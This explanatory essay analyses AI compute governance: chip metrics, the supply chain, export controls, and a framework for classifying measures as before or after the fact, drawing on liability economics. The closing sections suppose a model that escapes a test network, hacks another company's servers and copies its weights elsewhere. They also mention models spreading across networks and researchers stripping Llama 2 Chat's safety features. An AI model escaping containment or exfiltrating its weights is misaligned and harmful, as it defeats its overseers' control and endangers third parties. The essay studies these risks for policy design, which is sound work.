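# Governing AI through computing power: measures that act before and after the fact

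## What computing power is and why governments regulate it

Computing power, or compute for short, is the capacity of hardware to carry out calculations. In AI the term refers mainly to the specialised processors on which companies train and run their models. Compute governance means using that hardware to influence AI. Governments subsidise it, restrict who may have it, or require its owners to report on it. Some governments want an industry that doesn't depend on foreign data centres, others want to keep the best chips from military rivals, and some want early warning of AI systems that could do serious harm.

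*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of state action that were already under way. Governments were investing in domestic chipmaking and making compute cheaper for universities and others outside the big technology companies. The US was also controlling exports of chips to China and requiring reports of very large training runs.

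### Training, running and the chips that do both

An AI chip is a high-end data-centre processor that performs enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel. The usual reference point is Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in late 2022. The research organisation Epoch AI counts the world's stock of AI chips in "H100-equivalents" because the H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, according to its *AI Chip Sales*.

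Developers use these chips for training and inference. In training, a model learns from data as the computer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips working together. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code. A single answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but a popular service produces so many answers that the total becomes huge. Sastry and colleagues concluded that most AI compute went to inference, and cited Amazon's estimate of 90% for its own cloud. OpenAI, a leading developer, instead split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

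The quantity of compute matters because it roughly predicts what a model can do. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which show that a model's performance on its training task improves at a predictable rate as developers use more compute, though particular skills are harder to predict. Developers have responded by training with far more compute. The amount used for notable models doubled about every six months from 2010, and grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Chip performance per dollar improved far more slowly, doubling every two to two and a half years. Developers made up most of the difference by spending more on chips, and a purchase of tens of thousands of chips is hard to keep secret.

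### FLOP and TPP

Laws measure compute in two ways that are easy to confuse, since one is an amount of work and the other is a speed.

A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single calculation such as multiplying two numbers. The total number of FLOP in a training run measures its size.

Total processing performance, or TPP, describes how fast a chip is. US export controls use it, and the formula is short:

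TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to hold each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process. For the H100, the NVIDIA datasheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, with an asterisk for "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a model's weights. According to an earlier datasheet from NVIDIA (2024), speeds are half as high without it. TPP uses the lower figure, about 989 trillion. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives the H100 a TPP of about 15,800.

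The score multiplies speed by bit length because a chip that handles 8-bit numbers can usually process twice as many of them per second as 16-bit numbers. The H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second without sparsity, and 1,979 times 8 is about 15,800, the same score as at 16 bits. A manufacturer therefore can't lower a chip's score by quoting its speed at another precision.

Multiplying a chip's speed by its running time gives the number of operations it performs. A 2023 US executive order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. One H100 chip running at its peak 16-bit speed would need about 3,200 years to perform that many. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, the size of one that Amazon announced in 2023, would need about two months. Real training runs would take longer because they never reach peak speed, but these figures show why rules about very large training runs affect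 only organisations with very many chips.

### From the lithography machine to the AI developer

The supply chain for those chips starts with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which factories use to print the finest circuits on silicon. Sastry and colleagues identify only one manufacturer of these machines, the Dutch company ASML. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some analysts think chipmakers could produce high-end chips without it, though significantly less efficiently.

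ASML's customers include the foundries, which are factories that make chips to other companies' designs. The largest, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), took 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). TSMC's share rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025, according to Chang and Huang's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026).

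TSMC's share depends on how the industry is defined. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, includes companies that make their own chips, and expects TSMC to have 44% of this broader industry in 2026. Both the narrower and broader counts include chips for phones and laptops. The market for advanced chips alone is probably more concentrated, since TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for the finer manufacturing processes in 2020. TSMC does have competition in the most advanced processes. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both brought chips from their newest "2-nanometre" processes to market before TSMC did, but those were a laptop processor and a phone processor, not AI chips.

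Market shares have changed most in chip design. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors, which include the H100, at over 90%. By May 2026 Nvidia held about 70% of the AI chip market, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). These figures cover slightly different markets, so they don't measure the fall exactly, but the cause is fairly clear. Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft now design chips for their own use. Forecasters expect servers with such custom chips to make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026.

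In-house design has done little to reduce dependence on TSMC, though. Google designs the overall architecture of its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and Broadcom turns it into a physical design and orders the chips from TSMC, according to Epoch AI's methodology. TSMC also makes custom chips for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, according to Tom's Hardware. A control on chip factories would therefore still cover most of the world's AI chips, whereas a control on sales misses chips that their designers never sell.

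Epoch AI estimates in *Hyperscalers control most compute* that the five largest US cloud and data-centre companies, known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. These estimates are based on company accounts and analysts' reports, and have wide margins of error.

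All of the hyperscalers except Meta are also major compute providers, meaning that they rent out chips through the cloud. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million, nearly all rented from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. This makes a handful of providers useful to a regulator, because they already have contracts with the developers and bill them.

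Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share had fallen over time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. After the United States tightened its controls on the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of AI compute, at least by manufacturers' stated chip speeds. Epoch AI (2026) found no evidence of significant Huawei sales outside China. SMIC's revenue rose 20% in the second quarter of 2026, but TrendForce attributes the growth mainly to parts for PCs and notebooks and to supporting chips for AI servers.

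The concentration that researchers described in 2024 still holds worldwide, and it has increased among chip foundries and owners of computing power. It is weakest inside China, the main target of US controls, where buyers now have a domestic supplier whose sales the US government can't control through licensing.

### Four properties that make compute governable

Sastry and colleagues argue that for a government that wants to influence AI, compute is more practical to control than data, algorithms, researchers, or finished models, because it combines four properties.

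- **Detectability:** large-scale AI needs thousands of chips in big buildings that draw a great deal of power.
- **Excludability:** whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it.
- **Quantifiability:** an inspector can count chips and measure their speed.
- **Supply-chain concentration:** a few companies control the essential steps of production.

They scored compute against the alternatives as follows.

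| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply-chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The scores are judgements, not measurements. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by some of the same researchers, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that several co-authors worked at OpenAI and call suspicion of bias "healthy". Still, the main contrast is hard to dispute. Data and algorithms are information, so once somebody publishes them, anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and taking down the original doesn't remove the copies. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. A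 chip, on the other hand, can be in only one place at a time, and while one customer is using its full capacity, nobody else can use it.

Few organisations can produce a leading trained model, hence the "High" in the last row, but the finished model is a file that a developer can publish or a thief can steal. A single copy runs on so little hardware that nobody could reliably find every computer running it. This is the main reason Sastry and colleagues think rules on the use of AI are not enough for the most severe risks, and want some oversight of development too. Talent is also hard to regulate, because people, unlike chips, have rights, and no one has a good unit for measuring it.

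Compute scores highly on detectability and excludability, but both have limits. Large-scale AI computing is detectable because it uses so much power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips together need over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes. But a satellite image of a data centre doesn't show what the computers inside are calculating, and most large data centres do non-AI work. Compute is excludable because whoever physically has a chip can keep others from using it. That person could be a smuggler, so excludability helps governments only when they can reach whoever has the chip.

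Inspectors can measure compute precisely, but it is only a rough proxy for danger, which is what governments care about. AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, less than a thousandth of the 10^26 threshold. A threshold low enough to catch a dangerous specialised model trained with that little compute would also catch many harmless ones. Better algorithms and hardware also keep lowering the cost of reaching any given level of ability. Heim and colleagues reply that the most capable models will probably still come from the few developers with the most compute, as long as extra compute keeps making models more capable. That seems right for governing the frontier, but it does little to address the risk from a fixed level of capability that more people can afford each year.

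### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues sort the uses of compute governance into three capacities.

Visibility is the ability to know who is developing and using advanced AI, and how. A government gains visibility when, for instance, cloud companies report their largest customers or an official registry records who holds which chips.

Allocation is the ability to influence which AI projects go ahead, and who controls them, by changing who gets compute. Britain and the United States have both set up public schemes that provide researchers with AI compute. The US chip controls are also a form of allocation, because they withhold compute.

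Enforcement is the ability to respond when someone breaks a rule, or to make breaking it difficult in the first place. A cloud provider might cut off a developer that ignored a safety requirement, or a chip might have built-in limits that make a forbidden use difficult. The categories overlap; for example, cutting off a rule-breaker's computing power is enforcement through allocation.

The best-established tool of allocation is the export licence, a government's permission to send a controlled item to a recipient abroad. The exporter applies before shipping, and the licensing agency can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. In the United States that agency is the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the controls on AI chips for China, and a 2023 rule of the same title rewrote the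 entry for those chips, number 3A090 on the US control list. According to the text of the regulations on CustomsMobile, applicants must state the total TPP of the chips they want to export, which is the sum of each chip's TPP. A thousand H100s come to about 15.8 million. The 2022 rule also requires a licence for certain help that Americans give to chip production in China. A licence requirement acts before the shipment (ex ante), while a fine for shipping without one comes afterwards (ex post).

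## How to tell whether a measure acts before or after the fact

An export licence is easy to classify as ex ante, because the exporter needs it before the shipment leaves. Other compute measures are harder to classify. A developer's report on a finished training run comes after the training but usually before the public can use the model. Officials could correctly call the report either ex ante or ex post, depending on which event they have in mind.

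An ex ante measure requires or blocks something before a stated event, called the reference event, and an ex post measure applies because that event has already happened. Neither label means much until someone states the event. This is also true of policies outside AI. *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation*, a law review article, compares patents with research grants, which both encourage invention. A patent pays only once the invention is on the market, so relative to that event a patent is an ex post reward and a grant is an ex ante one. The article argues that this difference in timing can matter a great deal because governments and companies never have perfect information.

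### Step 1: name the event

Five events cover most of what a compute rule might refer to:

- chip transfer, when a buyer receives chips or a compute provider gives a customer access to rented ones
- start of training, when a developer begins the run in question
- end of training, when that run finishes and the developer has a trained model
- release, when people outside the company can use or download the model
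- harm, when someone suffers the damage that the rule exists to prevent

Each event can be ambiguous because it can happen more than once. Chips can be resold, so a licence for the manufacturer's sale may not apply to a resale two years later. Training can also end more than once, because developers often keep training a model after the main run. A draft agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues, one of eight proposals for international AI agreements compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), limits the main run to 10^24 operations and the training that follows to 10^23. Under such an agreement, a rule that refers to "the end of training" has to specify whether that is the end of the main run or of the later training.

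Harm can also come before a model is released. Sastry and colleagues warn that a model could cause serious harm while only its developer is using it, and that poor internal security might make this more likely. A safety check before release comes too late to prevent that kind of harm.

### Step 2: ask which has to wait

A measure is ex ante if someone must meet the duty before the event can go ahead, and ex post if the duty arises only once the event has happened.

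Sometimes a measure can take effect either before or after the event it is compared with. Suppose a law gives sellers 30 days to enter each chip sale in a registry. Relative to the sale, this is an ex post measure. Relative to the buyer's first training run, it is neither ex ante nor ex post, because the buyer could start training before or after the seller registers the sale. Such cases can reasonably be called "open". They matter because a regulator who wants to know about the chips before anyone trains on them might not find out in time.

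The test applies to harm indirectly, through earlier events. If a licence has to come before the transfer of a chip, it also comes before any harm that someone does with that chip.

The date of a law doesn't show whether a measure acts before or after the fact, because lawmakers write every rule in advance, including rules on compensation that no court will apply until somebody gets hurt. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a system for pausing dangerous training runs and arrange its parts by time. Governance, or setting the rules, comes first. Enforcement happens while companies sell and use compute, and verification checks afterwards whether they complied. This sequence is a good reminder that rules need checking, but it doesn't settle how to classify a particular measure, because verification can also happen during a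 training run. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe chips that would produce a secure record of their calculations, which an auditor could read in real time and might use to catch a forbidden run before it finished.

### Step 3: separate the rule from the penalty

A licence requirement applies before a shipment (ex ante), and the fine for ignoring it applies afterwards (ex post). The two need to be classified separately, even though they usually appear in the same law and people tend to talk about them as one measure.

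Al Ramiah and colleagues use income tax to explain the difference between proactive and reactive enforcement. Enforcement is proactive when an employer withholds tax before paying wages, and reactive when the tax authority collects back taxes after discovering an underpayment. In compute governance, they count customer checks and chip licences as proactive, and the seizure of illicit chips and fines on data centres as reactive.

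The same action can come before or after the fact. Sastry and colleagues point out that a regulator could withhold compute from a company that it expects to break the rules, or from one that has already broken them. The first refusal is ex ante relative to the violation, and the second is ex post. The second refusal may also prevent the company's next violation, so if there could be several violations, the classification needs to specify which one it refers to.

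Penalties are harder to classify because people anticipate them. For example, a company could earn $5 million from an unlicensed sale of chips but would be fined $40 million if caught. If it thinks there is a one-in-four chance that investigators will find out, the expected fine is $10 million, twice the profit, and a company that weighs the two will turn down the sale. The threat of the fine has then changed its behaviour before any chips are sold, which lawyers and economists call deterrence.

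The fine is still an ex post measure, because officials can't act on it until the chips have gone. If the company puts the chance of discovery at one in ten instead, the expected fine falls to $4 million and the company makes the sale. If deterrence counted as acting in advance, every penalty that worked would be ex ante and only the failures would be ex post, so the label would describe whether a measure worked instead of when it acts.

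An ex ante rule may not stop people who ignore it. An export licence requirement stops an honest exporter at the application stage, but smugglers don't apply for licences, so the government has to find the shipment or make them afraid of the penalty. Sastry and colleagues say that limits built into the hardware could make a forbidden computation impossible to run, whereas an ordinary penalty only makes it less attractive, but they stress that nobody has yet proved these mechanisms in practice.

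### Step 4: ask whether the measure informs or blocks

A measure can act in advance without stopping anything. The 2023 US executive order told developers to notify the government before a very large training run. That was an ex ante duty relative to the start of training, but it was a duty to give notice, not to get permission. (A further order revoked it in January 2025, as Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes.)

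Some proposals use both kinds of measure, depending on the size of the training run. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow runs above 10^22 operations to go ahead under monitoring, but prohibit those above 10^24. Two other proposals in their comparison would require a licence above 10^25 operations and prohibit runs above 10^27. A description such as "threshold of 10^25" is incomplete unless it also states what happens to a developer that crosses the threshold.

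A regulator can turn an informing measure into a blocking one by attaching a condition. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a developer that needs rented compute for a large deployment, where the provider could insist on seeing audit results first. An audit alone only produces information, but the condition stops the developer from getting the compute without one.

Measures that only provide information have their own role, because the other measures depend on information. A court can't punish a violation that nobody knows about, and a regulator can't sensibly refuse a licence if it knows nothing about the applicant. A chip registry, for instance, doesn't stop anyone from diverting chips, but its records could help investigators work out who was responsible.

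### Two hard cases

Suppose a law requires developers to report every training run above 10^26 operations within 60 days of finishing it. The report comes after the fact relative to training, but the law doesn't determine whether it comes before or after the model's release. If the developer releases the model six months after training ends, the regulator gets the report at least four months before release. If the developer releases it on day ten, the report may arrive about seven weeks afterward.

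One extra sentence barring the developer from releasing the model until it has filed the report would fix this. The report would then be ex post relative to training but ex ante relative to release and any harm that results from it. It would still only inform the regulator, unless the regulator also had the power to delay the release while it read the report.

Even the improved law has gaps. The developer can use the model internally before filing the report, and that use could already cause harm. A drafter could move the deadline to the first internal use, but would then have to decide whether safety testing counts as use. The report also describes the model only as it was on the day of filing, and later training can change it. Sastry and colleagues cite outside researchers who further trained Llama 2 Chat after Meta released it and removed its safety features, using $200 and a single graphics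 processor.

**A control built into the chip.** A manufacturer installs an on-chip control before selling the chip, but the control operates months or years later. The installation date therefore doesn't determine whether the control is ex ante. An aircraft's flight recorder is also installed in advance, but it is an ex post measure because investigators read it after a crash.

It helps to split the control into separate duties and actions. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a scheme called offline licensing, in which a chip can perform a fixed number of operations and then needs a new authorisation to continue. The scheme contains at least three measures:

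1. The manufacturer has to build the limit into the chip. This duty is ex ante relative to the transfer and to everything that follows.
2. The limit stops the chip when the allowance runs out. This happens after a training run has started, but before the run can reach a forbidden size.
3. The regulator decides whether to renew the allowance. It might refuse because the chip has turned up in a prohibited country. The refusal is ex post relative to the diversion, and ex ante relative to any training that the new holder was planning.

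A different on-chip control might only keep a log for a regulator to check later. The log would provide information without blocking the computation, and the check would be ex post relative to the computation. "On-chip" only describes where a control is, so the four steps are still needed to find out when it acts.

### Thirteen measures against the five events

The table follows one set of chips and one model through the five events in their usual order. "Open" means that the measure and the event can happen in either order.

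| Measure | Chip transfer | Start of training | End of training | Release | Harm | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | Ex ante | Ex ante | Ex ante | Ex ante | Ex ante | Blocks |
| Compute provider's check on a new customer | Ex ante | Ex ante | Ex ante | Ex ante | Ex ante | Informs; blocks if the provider must refuse some customers |
| Manufacturer's duty to build in an on-chip limit | Ex ante | Ex ante | Ex ante | Ex ante | Ex ante | Blocks sales of chips without the limit |
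| Registry entry after a sale | Ex post | Open | Open | Open | Open | Informs |
| Location check on a sold chip | Ex post | Open | Open | Open | Open | Informs |
| Notice of a planned training run | Open | Ex ante | Ex ante | Ex ante | Ex ante | Informs |
| Licence to train above a compute threshold | Open | Ex ante | Ex ante | Ex ante | Ex ante | Blocks |
| On-chip limit stopping an oversized run | Ex post | Ex post | Ex ante | Ex ante | Ex ante | Blocks |
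| Report on a finished run, due before release | Ex post | Ex post | Ex post | Ex ante | Ex ante | Informs |
| Audit of a run that the developer has declared | Ex post | Ex post | Ex post | Open | Open | Informs |
| Fine for exporting without a licence | Ex post | Open | Open | Open | Open | Penalises |
| Cutting off a customer who is training without a licence | Ex post | Ex post | Open | Open | Open | Penalises and blocks further use |
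| Damages paid to victims | Ex post | Ex post | Ex post | Ex post | Ex post | Penalises and compensates |

Only damages are ex post in every column. In ordinary speech, a fine for illegal exports and damages paid to victims are both "after the fact", but the government can impose the fine before anyone is hurt. Someone who says that AI rules should act ex post could mean either, and the two would lead to very different laws.

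Most of the open entries are open because the measure lacks a deadline or condition, which a drafter can often add. If a law banned training on unregistered chips, registration would become ex ante relative to the start of training. Fines are different, because nobody can set a date by which investigators will discover a violation.

In the harm column, "ex ante" means only that a measure comes before the harm. An agency grants an export licence before the chips cause any harm, for example, but it may approve a buyer who later misuses them.

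### How other classifications divide the same measures

There is no standard list of ex ante and ex post compute measures. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no standard way to sort compute policies and had developed their own categories by trial and error. Later researchers have mostly created new categories too.

Work on compute governance has paid more attention to what measures are for, whether they are technically ready and which chips they cover than to when they act. This is a little surprising, since timing is a familiar idea in the economics of law. In *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, Shavell (1993) sorted methods such as safety regulation, lawsuits, criminal enforcement and corrective taxes by the type of sanction, the stage at which someone acts, and who acts.

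Papers disagree about how to classify the customer check, for example. Sastry and colleagues list it under visibility, and Ansari lists it under monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten put it with the measures that authorise the use of chips, while Al Ramiah and colleagues call it proactive enforcement. The disagreement is mostly about step 4. The provider's record of its customers gives the government information, and the check is also a barrier if the provider has to turn some customers away.

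#### Visibility, allocation and enforcement (2024)

Sastry and colleagues sort measures by the capacity they give a government, which shows how measures at different times can depend on each other. For example, reports on the use of compute come before an accident but could be valuable afterwards. If investigators could trace harmful output to a particular model, the regulator could ask the compute provider to shut the model down and identify whoever was running it. The table above classifies reports only by when they are due, so it doesn't show this later use.

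The categories Sastry and colleagues use reveal less about timing. They first define "enforcement" as the ability to respond to violations, but later widen it to include prevention, and their examples lean toward prevention. One is a limit on the connections between chips, which would stop anyone from assembling a large cluster. Another would require several parties to approve a training run before it can start. The other two, remote control of chips and conditions on cloud access, could either prevent a violation or respond to one.

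Allocation is similarly ambiguous. It usually acts before the fact, and Sastry and colleagues call it a blunt tool because it depends on knowing beforehand which projects are likely to be harmful. But withholding compute can also be a punishment, as in step 3.

#### The hardware taxonomy (April 2026)

Ansari lists 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Ansari rates each one for technical readiness, from usable now to speculative, and for how well it suits domestic regulation, agreements between two states, a multilateral treaty and voluntary action by industry.

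The readiness ratings show how close a measure is to being usable, which its timing and purpose do not. In the table above, an export licence and a duty to build in an on-chip limit have the same timing entries. Governments already use export licences, but Ansari thinks such hardware limits still need research and development. A government that treated the two as alternatives could end up with a law that nobody can follow.

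Ansari says that enforcement can be proactive or reactive but doesn't mark which mechanisms are which. One entry, "compute licensing and registration", combines rules that act at different times. Ansari defines it as requiring a licence before a large training run, then gives the EU's AI Act as an example of existing law. But the duties that Ansari attributes to the Act for models trained with more than 10^25 operations are to assess and reduce risks and to report serious incidents. None of these duties requires a licence to train, and an incident report is due only after something has gone wrong. Someone who read only the heading might conclude that European developers already need permission to start a large run, which is a much stronger rule than the one Ansari describes.

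#### The comparison of eight proposals (July 2026)

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement of an international agreement into three problems: stopping monitored facilities from breaking the rules, making sure that new chips go to monitored facilities, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden. They conclude that the search for hidden chips will fail first as dangerous training runs come to need less compute.

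Neither of the other taxonomies treats hidden chips as a separate problem, and classifying measures by timing can easily obscure it. Notice of a planned run counts as an ex ante measure, but a developer with a secret data centre won't give it. Two of the eight proposals contain no measure for finding hidden facilities. One of them, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, which Koopmanschap also co-wrote, covers rules, enforcement and verification in order, so a proposal can evidently cover the full sequence in time and still have this gap.

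Grouping measures by the three problems also hides some differences in timing. The heading for stopping violations in monitored facilities includes approval before training, checks while chips are running and audits of finished runs. An audit can't prevent a run that is already over, though the prospect of one may deter a developer from lying about it. Koopmanschap and Barten also say little about penalties. Their scheme includes switching off chips, shutting down a whole facility as a last resort, and dismantling hidden capacity or bringing it under monitoring, but they acknowledge that they don't specify how the parties should respond to a detected violation or what would make that response a deterrent.

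Koopmanschap and Barten's approach suggests a sixth reference event, the date when a rule or agreement takes effect. Controls on transfers apply to chips that change hands after that date. For older chips, they rely on owners to declare what they have when their country joins the agreement, and on a search for undeclared chips. They cite Epoch AI's estimate that the world already has 20.2 million advanced AI chips. An export licence requirement that began tomorrow would apply to one of those chips only if its owner tried to export it.

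## When to prevent and when to penalise afterwards

Economists of law have compared preventing harm with penalising it since the 1970s, mostly for accidents and pollution. They define "before" and "after" relative to the harm, so a safety standard or licence applies before anyone gets hurt, while liability, the duty to pay for damage one has caused, applies afterwards. In 1977 Donald Wittman described this as a choice between monitoring inputs and monitoring outputs. Police who enforce a speed limit monitor an input to road accidents, while a lawsuit over a crash responds to the output. Compute is an input to AI, so most compute measures monitor inputs.

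Economists used to treat prevention and after-the-fact penalties as substitutes and recommend whichever was cheaper to run. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) gives an easy case for each. People cutting down a tree in their own yard take care because a neighbour could sue, and requiring a permit for every tree would cost far more than it was worth. For air pollution, writing good rules is cheaper than having everyone who breathes the air sue the polluters.

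### Four considerations

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four things that determine which approach works better:

- whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk
- whether whoever causes the harm could pay for all of it
- whether they might never face a lawsuit
- what each approach costs to administer

He thought governments' choices were broadly sensible on this basis. They leave ordinary accidents mainly to liability and directly regulate many activities that endanger health or the environment.

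For AI, the four considerations do not all favour the same approach. Knowledge favours liability, since a developer knows how it trained a model and what its tests found, while a regulator has to ask the developer for this information. Administrative cost usually favours liability too, because courts deal only with the cases people bring, while a licensing agency has to process every applicant. However, the agency would have few applicants for very large training runs, because these are so expensive. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues estimated that renting enough compute for 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million.

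The other two considerations favour prevention. Victims may be unable to trace a harm to the model that caused it, or the harm may be spread so thinly that nobody bothers to sue. A catastrophe could also cause more damage than the developer can pay for.

### When a firm can't pay for the harm

Suppose a developer can spend $50 million on a precaution that removes a 0.1% chance of an accident costing $200 billion. The precaution prevents an expected $200 million of harm, four times what it costs. But a developer with $20 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss from the accident is only $20 million. It therefore skips the precaution and saves $30 million on average.

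Lawyers call a firm "judgment-proof" when the harm it might cause is much larger than its assets, so even a very rich firm can be judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm. This person has no more reason to be careful than if the harm had been $30,000.

In the AI example, a developer with more than $50 billion would pay for the precaution. If the accident were ten times as costly and a tenth as likely, the expected harm would still be $200 million, but only a developer with more than $500 billion would pay for it. So liability works less well for rare, enormous accidents than for common, moderate ones, even when the expected harm is the same.

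The chance of escaping a lawsuit makes the problem worse. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell assumes that society wants to minimise the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x) × h

Here x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm. A firm that faces only liability minimises something else:

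x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

The firm's assets are y, and q is the probability that someone sues after an accident. The last term caps the firm's payment at the harm or its assets, whichever is smaller. If q is one half, the developer with $20 billion expects to pay only $10 million, and a developer would take the precaution only if it had more than $100 billion.

Limited assets distort a company's decisions about whether to take on a risky activity and how carefully to carry it out. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and might then spend too little on running it safely. A safety standard mainly corrects the second mistake, because a utility that meets the standard still doesn't pay for the remaining risk. An AI developer similarly decides whether to train a model and how carefully to do it. A licence to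 train can affect both decisions, but a simple cap on compute affects only whether the developer trains the model.

The type of liability also matters. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, whereas under negligence it pays only if it was careless. Suppose the $50 million precaution cuts the chance of the accident from 0.3% to 0.2%. Under strict liability, the developer with $20 billion expects to pay $60 million in damages without the precaution and $40 million with it, so it won't spend $50 million to save $20 million. Under negligence, taking the precaution frees it from liability altogether, so it spends the $50 million to save $60 million.

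Penalties after the fact lead a developer to take the right amount of care only if it knows what a court will count as careful. Kolstad and colleagues modelled firms that are unsure of this standard, where extra care reduces both the chance of an accident and the chance of being found negligent. In their model, a firm that knows the standard fairly well tends to be too careful, because a small safety margin greatly improves its chances in court. A firm with almost no idea of the standard tends to take too little care, because a bit more would hardly change those chances. They give genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example of great uncertainty. Advanced AI is probably similar, since courts have had few chances to decide what careful training looks like.

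### Using both

Governments often use both approaches at once. In the United States, drug companies must test a new medicine before the Food and Drug Administration will approve it, and they can still face lawsuits if the approved drug injures someone.

Kolstad and colleagues conclude that a government should set a lower safety standard when liability also applies than when it relies on the standard alone. They published a later version as Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), and Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) added what they called a mild premise to complete the argument.

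Shavell reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. In his model, the regulator can't tell how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard for all of them. This standard is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones. If the threat of lawsuits makes the dangerous firms do more than the standard requires, the regulator can lower the standard and spare the safer firms some expense.

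This advice is easy to misapply to AI, because Shavell's conclusion holds only if liability makes the dangerous firms take more care than the regulatory standard requires. When those firms have very few assets compared with the harm they could cause, or are very unlikely to be sued, liability adds nothing and regulation alone must control the risk. A developer's liability for faulty code is therefore a good reason to keep rules about faulty code light, but a poor reason to do the same for rules about catastrophes.

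Money also can't fully compensate someone for death or serious injury. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that combining prevention with penalties afterwards may be best in such cases, even when firms can pay all the damages they owe.

### Why rules on release and use can come too late

All of this supports acting before the harm, but a government could do that by regulating only the release and use of AI models, without intervening in training or chip sales. Sastry and colleagues give two reasons why that would not be enough for the most severe risks.

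One difficulty is finding every copy of a model. Keeping the weights private helps, but hackers or an insider could still steal them. The thieves might be criminals or a hostile state, and legal penalties would have less effect on them than on an ordinary company. In Shavell's model, q is close to zero in this case.

The other reason is that even a small deployment can do enormous damage. A regulator that monitors only models with very many users or control over critical infrastructure could miss one person who uses a model to design a dangerous pathogen or computer virus and then shares the design widely. Sastry and colleagues also think that future models might be able to spread themselves across computer networks.

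Controls on AI become much less effective once a model's weights have been leaked or released, because someone who obtains the weights doesn't need to repeat the training. With nuclear weapons, knowing how one works is often not enough to build one, because the builder still needs enriched uranium.

These are good arguments for overseeing development, but oversight doesn't require controlling compute. A law could require strong security and regular testing during training without mentioning chips. The reason to use compute is that it can show the government who is training powerful models, as long as those models need a lot of it.

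### An accident during testing

Rules on release also do not cover harm that a model causes during development. Sastry and colleagues point out that a model running inside the developer's network might have easier access to private code and its own weights.

Suppose a developer trains a large model on its own chips and then tests how well the model can break into computers. The engineers try to isolate the test network but configure it wrongly, and the model breaks into another company's servers. A safety report due before release would not have prevented this, because the break-in happened during testing.

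Most compute measures wouldn't have helped either. The developer bought its chips lawfully, so export licensing and customer checks wouldn't have blocked the sale. If the developer had notified the regulator of the training run, the regulator would have known that a powerful model was coming but would have learned nothing about the test network. An on-chip limit on very large training runs probably wouldn't have stopped the test, since testing a model takes far less compute than training it.

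A licence to train could have prevented the accident if it had come with the right conditions, such as a requirement that the regulator inspect the test network first. The compute threshold would have given the regulator a reason to be involved, but the protection would have come from the inspection. If the developer had rented its chips, the provider could also have shut the model down after someone noticed the attack. This would have limited the damage but not prevented the attack.

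Liability suits this accident fairly well, because a victim that can trace the attack can sue a developer with enough money to pay. But if the model had also copied its weights to computers elsewhere, and people had used those copies to attack thousands of organisations, the damage could have exceeded the developer's assets. The same configuration mistake might lead to either outcome, so the government can't rely on liability alone just because developers could pay for most such accidents.

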